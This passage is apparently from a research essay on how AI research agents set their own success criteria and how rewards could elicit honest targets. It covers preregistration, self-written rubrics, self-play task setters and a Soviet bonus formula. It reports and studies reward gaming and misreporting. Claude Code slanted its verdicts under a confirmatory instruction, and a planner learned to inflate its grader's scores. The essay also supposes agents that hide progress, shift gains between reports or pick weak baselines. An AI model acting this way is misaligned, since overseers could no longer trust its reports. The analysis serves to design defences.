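Claude Code's verdicts reversed even though its estimates barely moved. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing rules for what would count as support. Twelve of the 20 confirmatory plans had no such rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs found support.

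But the same figures suggest that a written rule gave little protection. Since 18 runs found support and only 12 had no rule, at least six of the eight runs with a rule also found support. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten under the neutral prompt. In one run, the agent acknowledged that its conclusion depended on the choice of summary statistic, then chose a looser one than its main analysis required.

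Claude Code was following an instruction, so this isn't evidence that it would slant a verdict unprompted. When the researchers only stated their belief that immigration reduced support for social policy, the agents' verdicts changed by no more than chance could explain. Codex barely responded to either prompt. Claude Code also received the confirmatory instruction before it wrote its plan, so it already knew which answer the user wanted when it decided whether to include a rule.

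One remedy is to stop the agent from judging its own results. *CONFIRM* (2026), a framework for brain-imaging research, has the agent turn a question into a machine-readable plan that includes the thresholds a finding must meet. The framework locks the plan before computing any statistics. Fixed scripts then run the analysis, and the framework determines whether the agent may report the claim as supported.

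### A trivial criterion, perfectly registered

A prediction can be registered in advance and still be trivial. An agent can publicly register the prediction that a language model will predict text better after training than before, follow its plan exactly and succeed, without teaching anyone anything.

Preregistration makes an agent set its success criterion before the experiment, but it doesn't determine how strict that criterion is. By ruling out extra attempts, it can keep the chance of a false success at 5% instead of letting it grow to 64%. If a false claim would meet the criterion 99% of the time, registering the criterion doesn't lower that rate. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains that a preregistered claim is more valuable when it is more specific and falsifiable. An agent can just as easily register a criterion that is too strict, such as one that a four-run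 experiment will almost certainly fail to meet even if the gain it is looking for is real.

Registered Reports can help with this, because reviewers see the plan while the researcher can still change it. But reviewers have to check whether a false claim would fail the test and a true one would pass, and they may not. The Dutch ethics committee that approved 50 trials asked only three teams to justify their assumptions. The promise to publish whatever the result also gives authors less reason to choose an easy test. An agent rewarded only for meeting its criterion still has that reason, and requiring it to register would just make it choose the easy test earlier.

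## What happened when AI systems were built or trained to write their own criteria?

An agent that registers its success criterion in advance still needs a good one. Several teams have built systems that write criteria as they work, and others have trained models to set tasks or plan experiments. Most report that the work improved. This doesn't prove that the criteria were good, because even a mediocre checklist makes an agent review its work. Testing a criterion's quality requires comparing it with something the system didn't write, such as an expert's criterion or a laboratory result.

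### A checklist before the experiment

*Learning to Evaluate Before Improving*, released in August 2026, describes AutoSciRub, which writes a rubric for a research task before the agent runs anything. It breaks a vague instruction into small scientific goals, then uses the literature and the data supplied with the task to work out what each goal requires. It turns these requirements into specific criteria that an agent can check. For the sorted-text question, such a rubric might ask for a shuffled baseline with equal tuning and for repeated runs. The agent uses the rubric to guide its experiments, then checks the finished work against each criterion and revises whatever falls short.

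AutoSciRub's gains were small on one benchmark and large on another. On ResearchClawBench, it raised scores by an average of 2.08 points across three models in the Codex scaffold, and by 2.95 points across three scaffolds running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On 20 randomly chosen research tasks from AstaBench, it raised scores by an average of 16.8 points.

The 40 tasks in *ResearchClawBench* (Xu et al., 2026) come from published papers in ten fields, and experts curated the rubrics used for grading. The agent's own rubric therefore moved its work slightly closer to what experts wanted. This is indirect evidence that the rubric was sensible, but a rubric also gives the agent another round of checking and revision, which could explain the improvement. A fairer test would compare the rubric with a generic checklist, using the same agent and the same number of revisions. Outside grading also matters because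 an agent graded on its own rubric would have a reason to write an easy one.

*FinAutoRubric* (2026) tests machine-written rubrics more directly. It scores eight responses to each financial research question under a machine-written rubric and an expert's, then measures how closely the two sets of scores agree. On one of three benchmarks, its rubrics produced scores closer to those from the experts' rubrics than almost all the alternatives did. On the other two, the differences from the best alternative were small enough to be noise.

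A system can also improve a rubric if it knows some of the right answers. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) starts with a competent general rubric and has a model use it to judge logged agent runs whose true outcomes are known. It then shows a model the runs that were misjudged and asks it to write a better rubric. The method keeps the version that agrees best with the true outcomes on separate runs, then freezes it. An agent working on an open question has no known outcomes to learn from in this way.

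### Rewriting the objective after seeing the results

Sometimes the flaws in a measure become obvious only after a system has optimized it. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, built a system called SAGA for this situation. Its inner loop is an ordinary optimizer, which proposes candidates such as molecules, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. Its outer loop changes what the optimizer is trying to achieve:

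1. A planner proposes measurable objectives and, if needed, their weights.
2. An implementer writes and tests a program that computes each objective, or reports that it can't be computed reliably.
3. The inner loop searches for candidates that score well.
4. An analyzer examines the candidates and their scores, and reports what is wrong with them to the planner.

In one application, SAGA designed antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*. When Du and colleagues ran the optimizer alone, it raised predicted antibacterial activity but produced molecules that looked less like usable drugs. With the outer loop running, the analyzer detected that activity and drug-likeness were moving in opposite directions, and that many top-scoring molecules contained chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly. The planner then added a score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug-likeness,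 and more of the next molecules passed the researchers' evaluation.

The researchers made and tested the top 28 molecules. Four of them cut bacterial growth by more than 80% when combined with a compound that makes the bacterium's outer membrane more permeable. Only one of the four also showed minimal toxicity to human cells at the dose needed to stop the bacteria. That molecule is chemically unlike known antibiotics but still needs to be more potent. Du and colleagues report laboratory tests only for SAGA's molecules, so it isn't clear how many such molecules the optimizer alone would have found.

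Du and colleagues evaluated SAGA's candidates with metrics that the system could not see while it ran, so revising its objective did not change the standard for its final result. In the sorted-text experiment, an agent could likewise change its development measure any number of times, as long as the final comparison used the registered one.

The antibiotic evaluation was not fully separate from SAGA's own objectives, because it included predicted activity, toxicity and novelty, which SAGA had been optimizing from the start. The analyzer can also end a run early if it decides that the candidates have met the goal. Without the outside evaluation, the agent would then be declaring success by a standard it had just rewritten.

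Du and colleagues have better evidence about the criterion itself from a second application, in which SAGA designed small antibodies to bind a protein involved in cancer. They tested 24, and three bound. SAGA's combined score separated those three from the rest (p = 0.03), while none of the individual scores reached p < 0.05. With only three successes, this doesn't show that the combined score predicts binding better than the individual ones, because a significant result and a non-significant one may differ very little. But the researchers did compare a machine-made criterion with laboratory results, which few others have done.

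SAGA can pursue only objectives that a program can compute, and people usually define the kind of object it designs. It could decide that a molecule should be more stable, but not whether to treat a disease with a small molecule or an antibody.

### An expected gain for every hypothesis

The agent in *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of what might be limiting its model's performance, with possible remedies and its confidence in each, from 0 to 1. It turns a remedy into a hypothesis with an expected gain, changes one thing in the code and measures the result. If the gain is at least as large as expected, the agent keeps the change and raises its confidence in the remedy. Otherwise, it undoes the change and lowers its confidence.

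To choose the next hypothesis, it takes the one with the highest

priority = confidence / (number of earlier attempts on the same problem + 1),

so repeated attempts on one problem push it towards another.

Pro² Agent won a medal in 70.7% of the 75 past machine learning competitions in MLE-Bench within 24 hours, and in 76.0% within 48 hours. Each figure comes from one run, and the rival systems used different models and hardware. In a more informative controlled comparison on 22 of the competitions, the full agent won medals in 89.4% of attempts, compared with 83.3% for a version that never updated its list and 56.1% for one that kept no list.

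None of these comparisons tested the expected gains separately. The agent treats its forecast as the minimum gain for success, so it deletes a change that gains 1.5 points if it expected 2, but keeps one that gains 0.2 if it expected 0.1. Even if its forecasts were unbiased, roughly half of its useful changes could fail this test. Bansal and colleagues found that language models' forecasts of gains tend to be too extreme, so ambitious ideas would probably fail more often.

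The agent would do better to record its forecast and the smallest gain worth keeping separately. It could then keep the 1.5-point gain and still learn that its forecast was too high. Chen and colleagues suggest that later versions could account for noise and repeat important measurements, which would also stop the agent from abandoning a remedy after one unlucky run.

The competitions supply the measure and the test data, so the agent writes only one part of the criterion, the forecast. Pro² Agent is therefore good evidence that agents work better when they track why they are failing, but weak evidence that they can set good targets.

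### One researcher's taste

An agent also needs a way to judge which questions are worth asking. Zhang and colleagues tried to provide one for their robot-navigation system with kkanbu, a network of linked statements that records one researcher's values and ways of reasoning. At four points in each experiment, such as when choosing the next hypothesis, the system could query kkanbu and receive an answer in the researcher's voice.

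Zhang and colleagues ran the system on eleven lines of research with the store and again without it:

| | With the store | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses falsified, among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best trained controller, on the researchers' 100-point measure | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments that adapted a controller after training | 5 | 0 |

The store didn't raise the scores. The version with the store did get the highest score, 92.4, but that came from a safety filter it added to an already trained controller. Zhang and colleagues point out that this was the best result from five settings tried on the evaluation data, so the score is probably a little too high.

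The store did change what the system investigated. Without it, the system diagnosed the same flaw in its training demonstrations in about seven separate lines of research before one of them fixed it. With the store, the system used a failure in one line to inform the design of another within a day. Once, an answer from the store led the system to replace an analysis built to confirm its hypothesis with a test that could refute it, and the test found a real weakness in open ground. The new test was a clearly better criterion, but this is a single case.

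The fixed experiment records seem to have kept both versions honest about their results. In one line of research, the version without the store gained 2.6 points and recorded its hypothesis as falsified because it had predicted a gain of at least 3. A gain of 2.6 could still be worth having, and readers can decide for themselves because the record shows both numbers.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A different researcher operated each version, so some of the differences could come from the researchers' skill. Both versions also had the same measure and the same requirement to state what would falsify each hypothesis, which already contained much of the researcher's judgement. So the experiment can't show what the store would add to a system that had to invent its own measure.

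### Rewarding tasks of intermediate difficulty

All these systems get their criteria from instructions and scaffolding. A developer could instead train a model to set better criteria, but would need a way to reward good tasks. The most common approach is self-play, in which one model, or one copy of a model, sets tasks and another tries to solve them. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the task setter earns the most for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

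The idea predates today's language models. In 2018 work by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, one copy of an agent did a task in a simulated world and a second copy had to repeat or undo it. The first copy earned more reward when the second took longer, but it could not set an impossible task because it had to do the task itself.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a simple reward for the task setter. If the solver succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the setter earns

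reward = 1 − 2 |p − ½|.

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the solver succeeds half the time (p = ½). It falls to 0 when the solver always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0), because in both cases the reward is 1 − 2 × ½.

Tasks that the solver always or never solves earn no reward because the solver can't learn from them. The usual training method compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task, and makes the better ones more likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none is better than the average and the solver doesn't change. The variance of a success-or-failure reward is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. When Pro² Agent tried to train a small model on competition mathematics, the model never produced a correct answer, so the training had no effect.

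Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, chose a different curve. Their setter earns nothing if the solver always or never succeeds, and 1 − p otherwise. The two rewards compare as follows, leaving out R-Zero's penalty for questions that resemble each other:

| Successes in ten attempts | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
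| 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say that the setter's reward is highest for moderately difficult tasks, but their formula gives a higher reward for one success in ten attempts than for five. In practice, the setter can't rely on getting just one success, because a very hard task usually produces none. If the solver's true chance of success is q, the setter's average reward over ten attempts is (1 − q) − (1 − q)¹⁰, which is highest when q is about 23%. When q is 1%, the average reward is only about 0.09.

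Either reward would discourage a research agent from setting a criterion that any result would meet or that none could, but neither gives the agent a reason to choose a meaningful one. For example, "Guess the result of a coin toss" has a success rate of one half, so it would earn R-Zero's maximum reward.

### Ambiguous and degenerate tasks

Absolute Zero avoids some bad tasks by using programs. The setter writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct output. The solver is then given two of the three (program, input and output) and has to work out the other. Training only on these tasks raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 10.9 points, and that of a version already specialized in code by 15.2. Zhao and colleagues also saw a model based on Llama 3.1 occasionally write alarming reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment".

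R-Zero, which has no such checker, asks the solver the same mathematics question ten times and treats the most common answer as correct. Over three rounds, this still raised one small model's average on mathematics tests by about 6.5 points. The questions got harder, as intended, but the share of training answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judging by samples that Huang and colleagues checked against GPT-4o's answers. After more rounds, the solver's performance also fell.

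The reward in R-Zero doesn't distinguish a hard question from a badly worded one. If half the solver's answers agree because the question has two reasonable readings, the setter earns the full reward. Huang and colleagues try to remove such questions by training only on those where three to seven of the ten answers agree, but an ambiguous question can easily fall in that range. If the solver gives the same wrong answer every time, the question counts as one it always solves.

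Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline, because the smallest model began to get worse when about 71% of its training answers were correct, while a larger one kept improving until the figure was below 50%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes its work less varied. When one model filled both roles, its answers were less accurate from the start (63% correct instead of 71% in a separate check), and its performance peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence when a model solves problems it has set itself. That is a reason to have a separate agent review a research agent's criterion.

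Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, examined whether a better reward could prevent such failures. They varied the rewards and also whether a filter, which they call a gate, kept bad tasks out of training. The gate accepted a program only if it ran successfully and printed the same output twice. They used Python and a tiny invented language whose programs always give a single whole number:

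| Gate | Solver's reward is for | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement with its other answers | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct answers | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement with its other answers | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the invented language. With the gate on, training worked even when the solver's reward was unrelated to the correct answer. Without the gate, no reward prevented collapse in Python. The training set filled with programs whose output depended on details like how the computer rounded a number or ordered a set, so there was often no stable answer to learn. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong.

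Pu and colleagues write the setter's reward as 1 minus the solver's success rate, without Absolute Zero's cutoff for tasks that the solver never solves. The setter could therefore get a high reward for broken tasks, which makes the experiment a harsh test of training without a gate. However, broken tasks weren't the only cause of collapse, because the solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed in the invented language, where every task has a definite answer.

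In another experiment, Pu and colleagues let the gate admit a small share of the failed programs. At 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its actual accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Its accuracy on held-out problems didn't collapse until the share was much higher, so an agent that tracked only its final scores would have noticed the problem late. A research agent could apply a similar gate to its criterion by running the whole evaluation twice on identical models and rejecting the criterion if the verdict changes.

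A task can pass an automatic check without being useful. In automated theorem proving, a checker can confirm every proof, yet Chen and Li (2026) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that the setters, the models that write the problems, tend to produce theorems that are artificially complicated and not fundamental. They propose rewarding variety among the theorems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) supplements the setter and solver with a Guide that judges the quality of each problem, and shows the setter problems that the solver hasn't yet solved. When the researchers removed either the Guide or the unsolved problems, the setter ended up producing degenerate problems that didn't help the solver.

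Other successors change the reward or extend the method to new kinds of work:

- *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents, and its setter earns less for simple questions as the solver improves.
- *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the reward for difficulty with one that depends on where a task moves the solver.
- *Explorer-Zero* (2026) sets long tasks made up of smaller ones, and gives the setter nothing for a task whose completion can't be verified.

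Training the setter seems to help. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model writes optimization problems as stories, then turns the stories back into equations and code. Without training for the setter, average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 75.1%. Without the store of earlier problems, it fell further, to 72.9%. In R-Zero, a trained setter improved mathematics results by 4.9 points for one model but only 1.6 for a larger one from the same family.

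These results measure the solver's performance, so they show that the tasks were good practice, but not that a trained setter would choose a good test of a scientific claim. A practice problem can teach a model even if nobody cares about the answer, but a research agent's success criterion has to settle a question that somebody cares about.

### Learning from published papers

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) came closest to training a model to design good tests. The model learned to write research plans, including the experiments and how to evaluate them. For each of 6,872 machine learning papers, a language model extracted the problem the researchers had faced and a list of requirements for a good plan (a rubric). A second model cut each list to ten items. One problem, for example, was how to improve the instructions that language models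 read before using software tools. Its rubric required the plan to compare successive versions of the instructions and set a rule for when to stop revising them.

The model in training saw only the problem. A frozen copy of the original model graded its plan with the rubric, using

reward = items satisfied / total items − penalty,

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required format. An item counts only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The grader doesn't need to be better than the planner at research, because it has a list of what to look for.

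Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 problems, with three experts on each. They spent 225 hours on it:

| Question | Share preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which investigates more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
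| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The soundness question covers rival explanations and whether the experiments are robust tests of the hypotheses, so the experts thought that training had improved the criteria in the plans, not just the writing. But the average overall score rose only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and nobody carried out the plans. The lower feasibility scores suggest that an agent could learn to propose more rigorous tests than it has the resources to run.

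The experts also checked the rubrics and judged 84% of the items necessary for a good plan. That is reassuring for rubrics written by a model, but a good plan could still do without about one item in six. Because the model had read the paper, some items may favour the paper's solution over an equally good alternative. *PaperGym* (2026), which builds on this work, derives some criteria from the research question alone and others from the question and the paper's answer. A plan that uses a different approach can at least earn credit under the first kind.

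A planner can also learn to raise its grader's scores without writing better plans. After about 120 training steps, the frozen copy's scores kept rising, but those of a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped rising with them. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail. The frozen copy also rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient, while Claude rated them as less and less so. The experts' feasibility ratings suggest that Claude was right. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, which they could choose only because they had a second grader that wasn't used in training.

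They also trained models on medical papers and on recent preprints in eight quantitative fields, with relative gains of 12–22% over the original model. Those figures come from a panel of three AI models, which agreed only modestly with the human experts on machine learning plans (0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It is therefore much less certain that an agent can plan a sound medical trial than that it can plan a machine learning experiment.

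The rubrics also leave out the numerical part of the success criterion. Goel and colleagues told the model that wrote them to avoid specific outcome numbers, since a planner can't know in advance what an experiment will find. That is fair when grading a plan, but the training therefore gave the planner no practice in deciding how large a gain to aim for or estimating its chance of achieving it.

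## What reward would make an agent state an honest target?

Goel and colleagues trained a model to plan better experiments, but not to predict how large a gain an experiment would produce. Training an agent to predict this requires a reward based on the target it names, and the obvious rewards would teach it to name bad targets.

If an agent's reward is the amount by which it beats its own target, its best strategy is to set the lowest target that will be accepted. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003), a critique of company budgeting, describes a regional sales head at a large drinks company who did this. He forecast far too little demand so that he could easily beat the forecast. The operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's main product over a holiday season. If the reward instead grows with the target, regardless of the result, the agent's best strategy is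 to promise an impossibly large gain.

A natural compromise is to give the agent a reward equal to its target if it meets the target, and zero otherwise. Suppose an agent expects to beat the baseline by 2 points, and its gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. It maximizes its expected reward by setting a target of about 1.67, which it would meet 63% of the time. A second agent also expects 2 points, but with a standard deviation of only 0.2. Its best target is about 1.68, which it would meet 94% of the time. The targets are almost identical, so someone comparing them couldn't tell that the second agent is much more likely to meet its target.

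### A Soviet bonus formula

Soviet planners faced the problem of low targets across a whole economy, because factory managers earned bonuses for beating the plan and so had good reason to understate what their factories could produce. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses a bonus formula that the government began to introduce in 1971. The planners proposed a target and a bonus, and the factory could then raise or lower the target, which raised or lowered the bonus accordingly.

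Applied to a research agent, and leaving out a constant, the formula works as follows. The agent names a target t, achieves a gain y, and earns

βt + α(y − t) if y is at least t,

βt − γ(t − y) if y is less than t,

where α is smaller than β, and β is smaller than γ. Each promised point earns β, each point beyond the promise earns only α, and each missing point costs γ.

An agent that knows exactly what it will achieve earns the most by promising exactly that. If it is going to gain 2 points, it earns 2β by promising 2. It would earn less by promising 1, which gives β + α, or by promising 3, which gives 3β − γ.

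An uncertain agent has to weigh the two errors. Suppose it raises its target slightly. If the result still exceeds the target, the agent earns β instead of α on the difference, so it gains β − α per point. If the result falls short, it earns β but pays γ, so it loses γ − β per point. The best target is where these balance:

P(y ≥ t) × (β − α) = P(y < t) × (γ − β).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so

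P(y ≥ t) = (γ − β) / (γ − α).

The right-hand side of the formula doesn't depend on the experiment, so whoever sets the coefficients decides how likely the agent should be to meet its target, and the agent works out which target has that chance of success. The Soviet rules required α to be at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it. If both differences are exactly 30%, the formula gives 0.3/0.6, so a factory should name a target it has an even chance of meeting.

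The table shows what the first agent, with an expected gain of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1, would earn on average under two sets of coefficients:

| Target | Chance of meeting it | Average reward if α, β, γ are 0.5, 1, 3 | Average reward if they are 0.2, 1, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| 1.16 | 80% | **1.30** | 1.22 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 2.84 | 20% | 0.04 | **1.72** |
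| 4 | 2% | −2.02 | 1.59 |

With coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 3, the optimal chance of success is 2/2.5, or 80%, and the target with that chance is about 1.16. The second agent, with its smaller standard deviation, would name 1.83 and also succeed 80% of the time. With coefficients of 0.2, 1 and 1.2, the optimal chance is 0.2/1, or 20%, and the first agent's target is about 2.84. A developer can therefore ask for an ambitious target without asking the agent to pretend that it will probably reach it.

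In the last row, under the second set of coefficients, a hopeless target of 4 earns only 0.13 less than the best one. Larger penalties can't do much about this, because to get targets with a 20% chance of success, the developer has to make γ − β a quarter of β − α, and β − α has to stay below β for the agent to earn anything for exceeding its target. So when the developer wants ambitious targets, the formula discourages timid ones much more strongly than impossible ones.

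### Paying for results and for accuracy

A little algebra turns the same reward into

βy − (β − α)(y − t) if y is at least t,

βy − (γ − β)(t − y) if y is less than t.

The first term, βy, rewards performance and doesn't depend on the target. The rest is a penalty for naming the wrong target. Statisticians call this penalty quantile loss, or pinball loss, and use it to train models that predict a chosen percentile. With coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 3, the agent loses 0.5 for each point by which the result exceeds the target and 2 for each point by which it falls short. The average penalty is smallest when the target is the 20th percentile of the possible results, which the agent beats 80% of the time. Even then, the penalty averages 0.70, which reduces the agent's average reward from 2 to 1.30.

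When the rewards for accuracy and results are separate, a developer can change how much accuracy matters without changing the reward for results. The developer can also ask for two targets, one the agent should meet 80% of the time and one it should meet 20% of the time, and apply a penalty to each. In the example, the targets would be 1.68 points apart, and a reader could see from the gap how unsure the agent was.

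Honest targets can still be wrong, because an agent can only report what it believes, and agents tend to be overconfident. Suppose the agent in the example expects 3 points when its true average is 2. It will set a target of 2.16, reach it only 44% of the time, and earn an average reward of 0.87 instead of 1.30. One missed target would teach it little, but training on this reward over many experiments should push its targets down.

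The derivation also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward. A manager who dreads a bad year more than he enjoys a good one will name a safer target, as Weitzman shows. If a point of reward matters twice as much, on average, when the agent falls short, the 80% target becomes an 89% target (0.78 points), and the 20% target becomes a 33% target (2.43 points). This may matter less for language models than for managers, because language models are usually trained to raise their average reward. Readers could also detect it in an agent's record, because the agent would meet its supposed 80% targets 89% of the time.

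### Stopping at the target

Under the first set of coefficients, the last point before the target is worth 3 to the agent and the next one only 0.5. If another point would take computing time worth 0.8, the agent should work hard until it reaches the target and then stop. An agent that earned a flat 1 per point would continue. This incentive to stop at the target is a serious drawback because agents already tend to stop early.

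Stopping at the target does less harm in a factory, because other factories plan around the steel it has promised and may have no use for unexpected steel. Weitzman counts the extra effort a factory makes below its target as an advantage, because it makes the target a more reliable guide to deliveries. He recommends setting β to the value of a promised unit, α to the value of an unexpected one, and γ to the loss from falling one unit short.

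An unexpected research result is usually worth almost as much as a predicted one, so by Weitzman's rule α should be close to β. Coefficients of 0.9, 1 and 1.4 lead to the same target of 1.16, with the same 80% chance of reaching it, and the agent now has reason to continue as long as another point costs less than 0.9. However, the incentive to be accurate is weaker, because all the penalties are a fifth of what they were. Naming a target of 0 instead of 1.16 used to lower the agent's average reward by 0.32 and now lowers it by 0.06, a difference that could easily be lost in training noise. If the budget is fixed and the scaffold makes the agent use it, the developer can keep the larger penalties.

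Jensen objects more broadly to any reward that is nonlinear near a target, because people cheat when their results are close to it. Managers at one heavy-equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that they could book the sale in time for their bonuses. The company then finished the machines, at great expense, in a warehouse near the customer.

A research agent could do something similar in its reports. Suppose it sets a target of 1.16 points in each of two experiments, then improves by 3.16 points in the first and 0.16 in the second. If it can hold back a one-point improvement from the first and report it in the second, its reward falls by 0.5 on the first and rises by 3 on the second, although it has discovered nothing more.

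Jensen would remove targets from pay and reward performance along a straight line, which leaves only βy in Weitzman's notation. The agent would have no reason to understate what it can do, but also no reason to be accurate, because every target would earn the same. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) notes that the truth is one of several best announcements under linear pay but the only one under the Soviet formula. A manager with nothing to gain by lying might tell the truth out of decency, but the reward would not teach a model in training which target to name.

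A linear reward wouldn't end the cheating, either. Jensen cites a laboratory study in which people who narrowly missed a goal lied about their performance 48% of the time when they were paid for meeting it and 34.8% of the time when they weren't. Among people told only to do their best, the figure in similar circumstances was 14.8%. Whatever the reward formula, the scaffold should measure y itself rather than rely on the agent's report.

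### When a good result raises the next target

Planners tend to base next year's target on this year's output, so a factory that does well gets a harder target the next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this practice an almost universal feature of economic planning. The resulting temptation to hold back output is called the ratchet effect.

The constant left out of the Soviet formula above can give an agent a reason to hide progress. A factory earned β only on the part of its target above the planners' proposal, so a higher proposal meant a smaller bonus. Suppose each extra point an agent achieves today raises tomorrow's proposal by 0.6. With β at 1, that point reduces tomorrow's reward by 0.6. If the agent has already met its target, the point adds only 0.5 to today's reward, so the agent gets more reward overall by hiding it.

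The Soviet government meant to limit the ratchet effect by fixing the proposals and coefficients for five years at a time. Weitzman's 1976 analysis does not model the ratchet mathematically, but he thought the reform would weaken it without eliminating it. In lecture slides, Grigoriadis attributes the scheme's failure in practice to the ratchet. That is plausible, but one line in a lecture is weak evidence for a claim about a whole economy.

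Freixas and colleagues worked out when a factory gains by holding back output. In their two-year model, the planner can't see whether a factory is productive, but judges this from its first-year output before setting the second-year terms. If a factory reveals that it is productive, those terms leave it no surplus. A productive factory will therefore imitate an unproductive one if the profit it gives up in the first year is smaller than the profit it protects in the second. They find that the ratchet effect also arises under the new Soviet formula.

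The planner would do at least as well by committing to the second year's terms in advance, and those terms can include a rule for revising them. Freixas and colleagues report that Holmstrom's *Design of Incentive Schemes and the New Soviet Incentive Model* (1982) showed that a revision rule announced beforehand is better than a fixed scheme, despite the ratchet. They doubt that real planners can make such a promise, since planners can change their minds and their successors may not feel bound. An AI developer can make this commitment more easily, because it can write the rule into the training code before the first experiment.

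Competition also helps. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which substantial ratchet effects nearly disappeared when the researchers introduced competition between firms or between workers. Several copies of one model might not compete in the same way, since they might all learn to hold back.

An agent that works on one experiment and remembers nothing afterwards has no reason to hold back results to keep later targets easy. But research loops often raise the target after each success. In Karpathy's *autoresearch*, the score of each change the agent keeps becomes the score the next change has to beat. If an agent received a fixed reward for every new record, it would get more reward by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. Rewarding it for the total improvement over the original baseline would remove that incentive.

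The target shouldn't determine the agent's budget either. Suppose the agent gets extra computing time if it names a target of 2 instead of 1.16, and the extra time raises its expected gain from 2 points to 3. Naming the higher target then raises its average reward from 1.30 to 2.29 under the first set of coefficients, even if another project could have used the time better. The developer can avoid this by fixing the budget before asking for the target, or by deducting from the agent's reward for the computing time it uses.

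### An honest target on an easy scale

Weitzman's model takes a factory's inputs and its mix of products as given, so the factory chooses how much to promise but not what to count. This assumption is the model's most serious gap for research agents. An agent that sets its whole success criterion also chooses the measure, the test data and the baseline, so it can state an honest target on a scale that makes success easy.

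In an earlier example, an agent that tried 50 settings of its own method and only one of an equally good baseline gained a false lead of 2.25 points. If that lead is added to the 2 points in the present example and the standard deviation stays at 1, the agent expects 4.25 points. It states a target of 3.41, meets it 80% of the time, and earns 3.55 instead of 1.30. The target is still honest, but weakening the baseline added 2.25 to the reward, more than the 1.30 earned by the original research.

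Rewarding only accuracy doesn't solve this. Without the βy term, the agent's average penalty is 0.70 times the standard deviation of its results, so it has an incentive to choose a measure it can predict almost exactly, such as whether a trained model beats an untrained one. The gain on that measure is also very large, so a trivial criterion does well under either half of the reward.

Ratios make the problem worse. Jensen has a rule of thumb that any performance measure that is a ratio is wrong, because people can improve it by shrinking the denominator. He compares a $1,000 investment that returns 40% with a $10,000 investment that returns 20%. If capital costs 10%, the first makes $300 after that cost and the second makes $1,000, but a manager paid on percentage return will choose the first. A research agent rewarded for percentage improvement can likewise be expected to look for a baseline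 with a score close to zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro would have received a very large reward for its 9.8-fold improvement on a nearly useless object detector.

Adding more measures doesn't help by itself. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977), a comment on Weitzman's paper, extended the analysis to multiple objectives. But somebody still has to decide how much a point on one measure is worth in points on another, and an agent that decides this itself can give the most weight to whichever measure is easiest.

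The simplest remedy is for someone else to set the measure, test data and baseline before the agent names its target. The agent still chooses its method and how much to promise. This would work for the sorted-text experiment, where bits per byte is an obvious measure and a separate agent could tune the model trained on shuffled text.

For more open questions, finding a good measure is part of the research, so the developer could let the agent propose one but have a separate agent build the strongest baseline it can. The first agent's gain, y, would be its lead over that baseline. Merely training a model would no longer count as an achievement, because the separate agent would train one too.

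That still leaves measures on which the agent's method does unusually well but which nobody cares about. A reviewer could score each proposed measure for importance before the experiment and multiply α, β and γ by that score. The agent's chance of meeting its target would stay at 80%, because that chance depends only on the coefficients' relative sizes, but a worthless measure would earn nothing. The scheme would then depend on the reviewer's judgment. If the reviewer is a language model, the agent may learn to propose measures that merely sound important, much as Goel and colleagues' planner learned to satisfy its grader.

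### Has anyone trained a language model this way?

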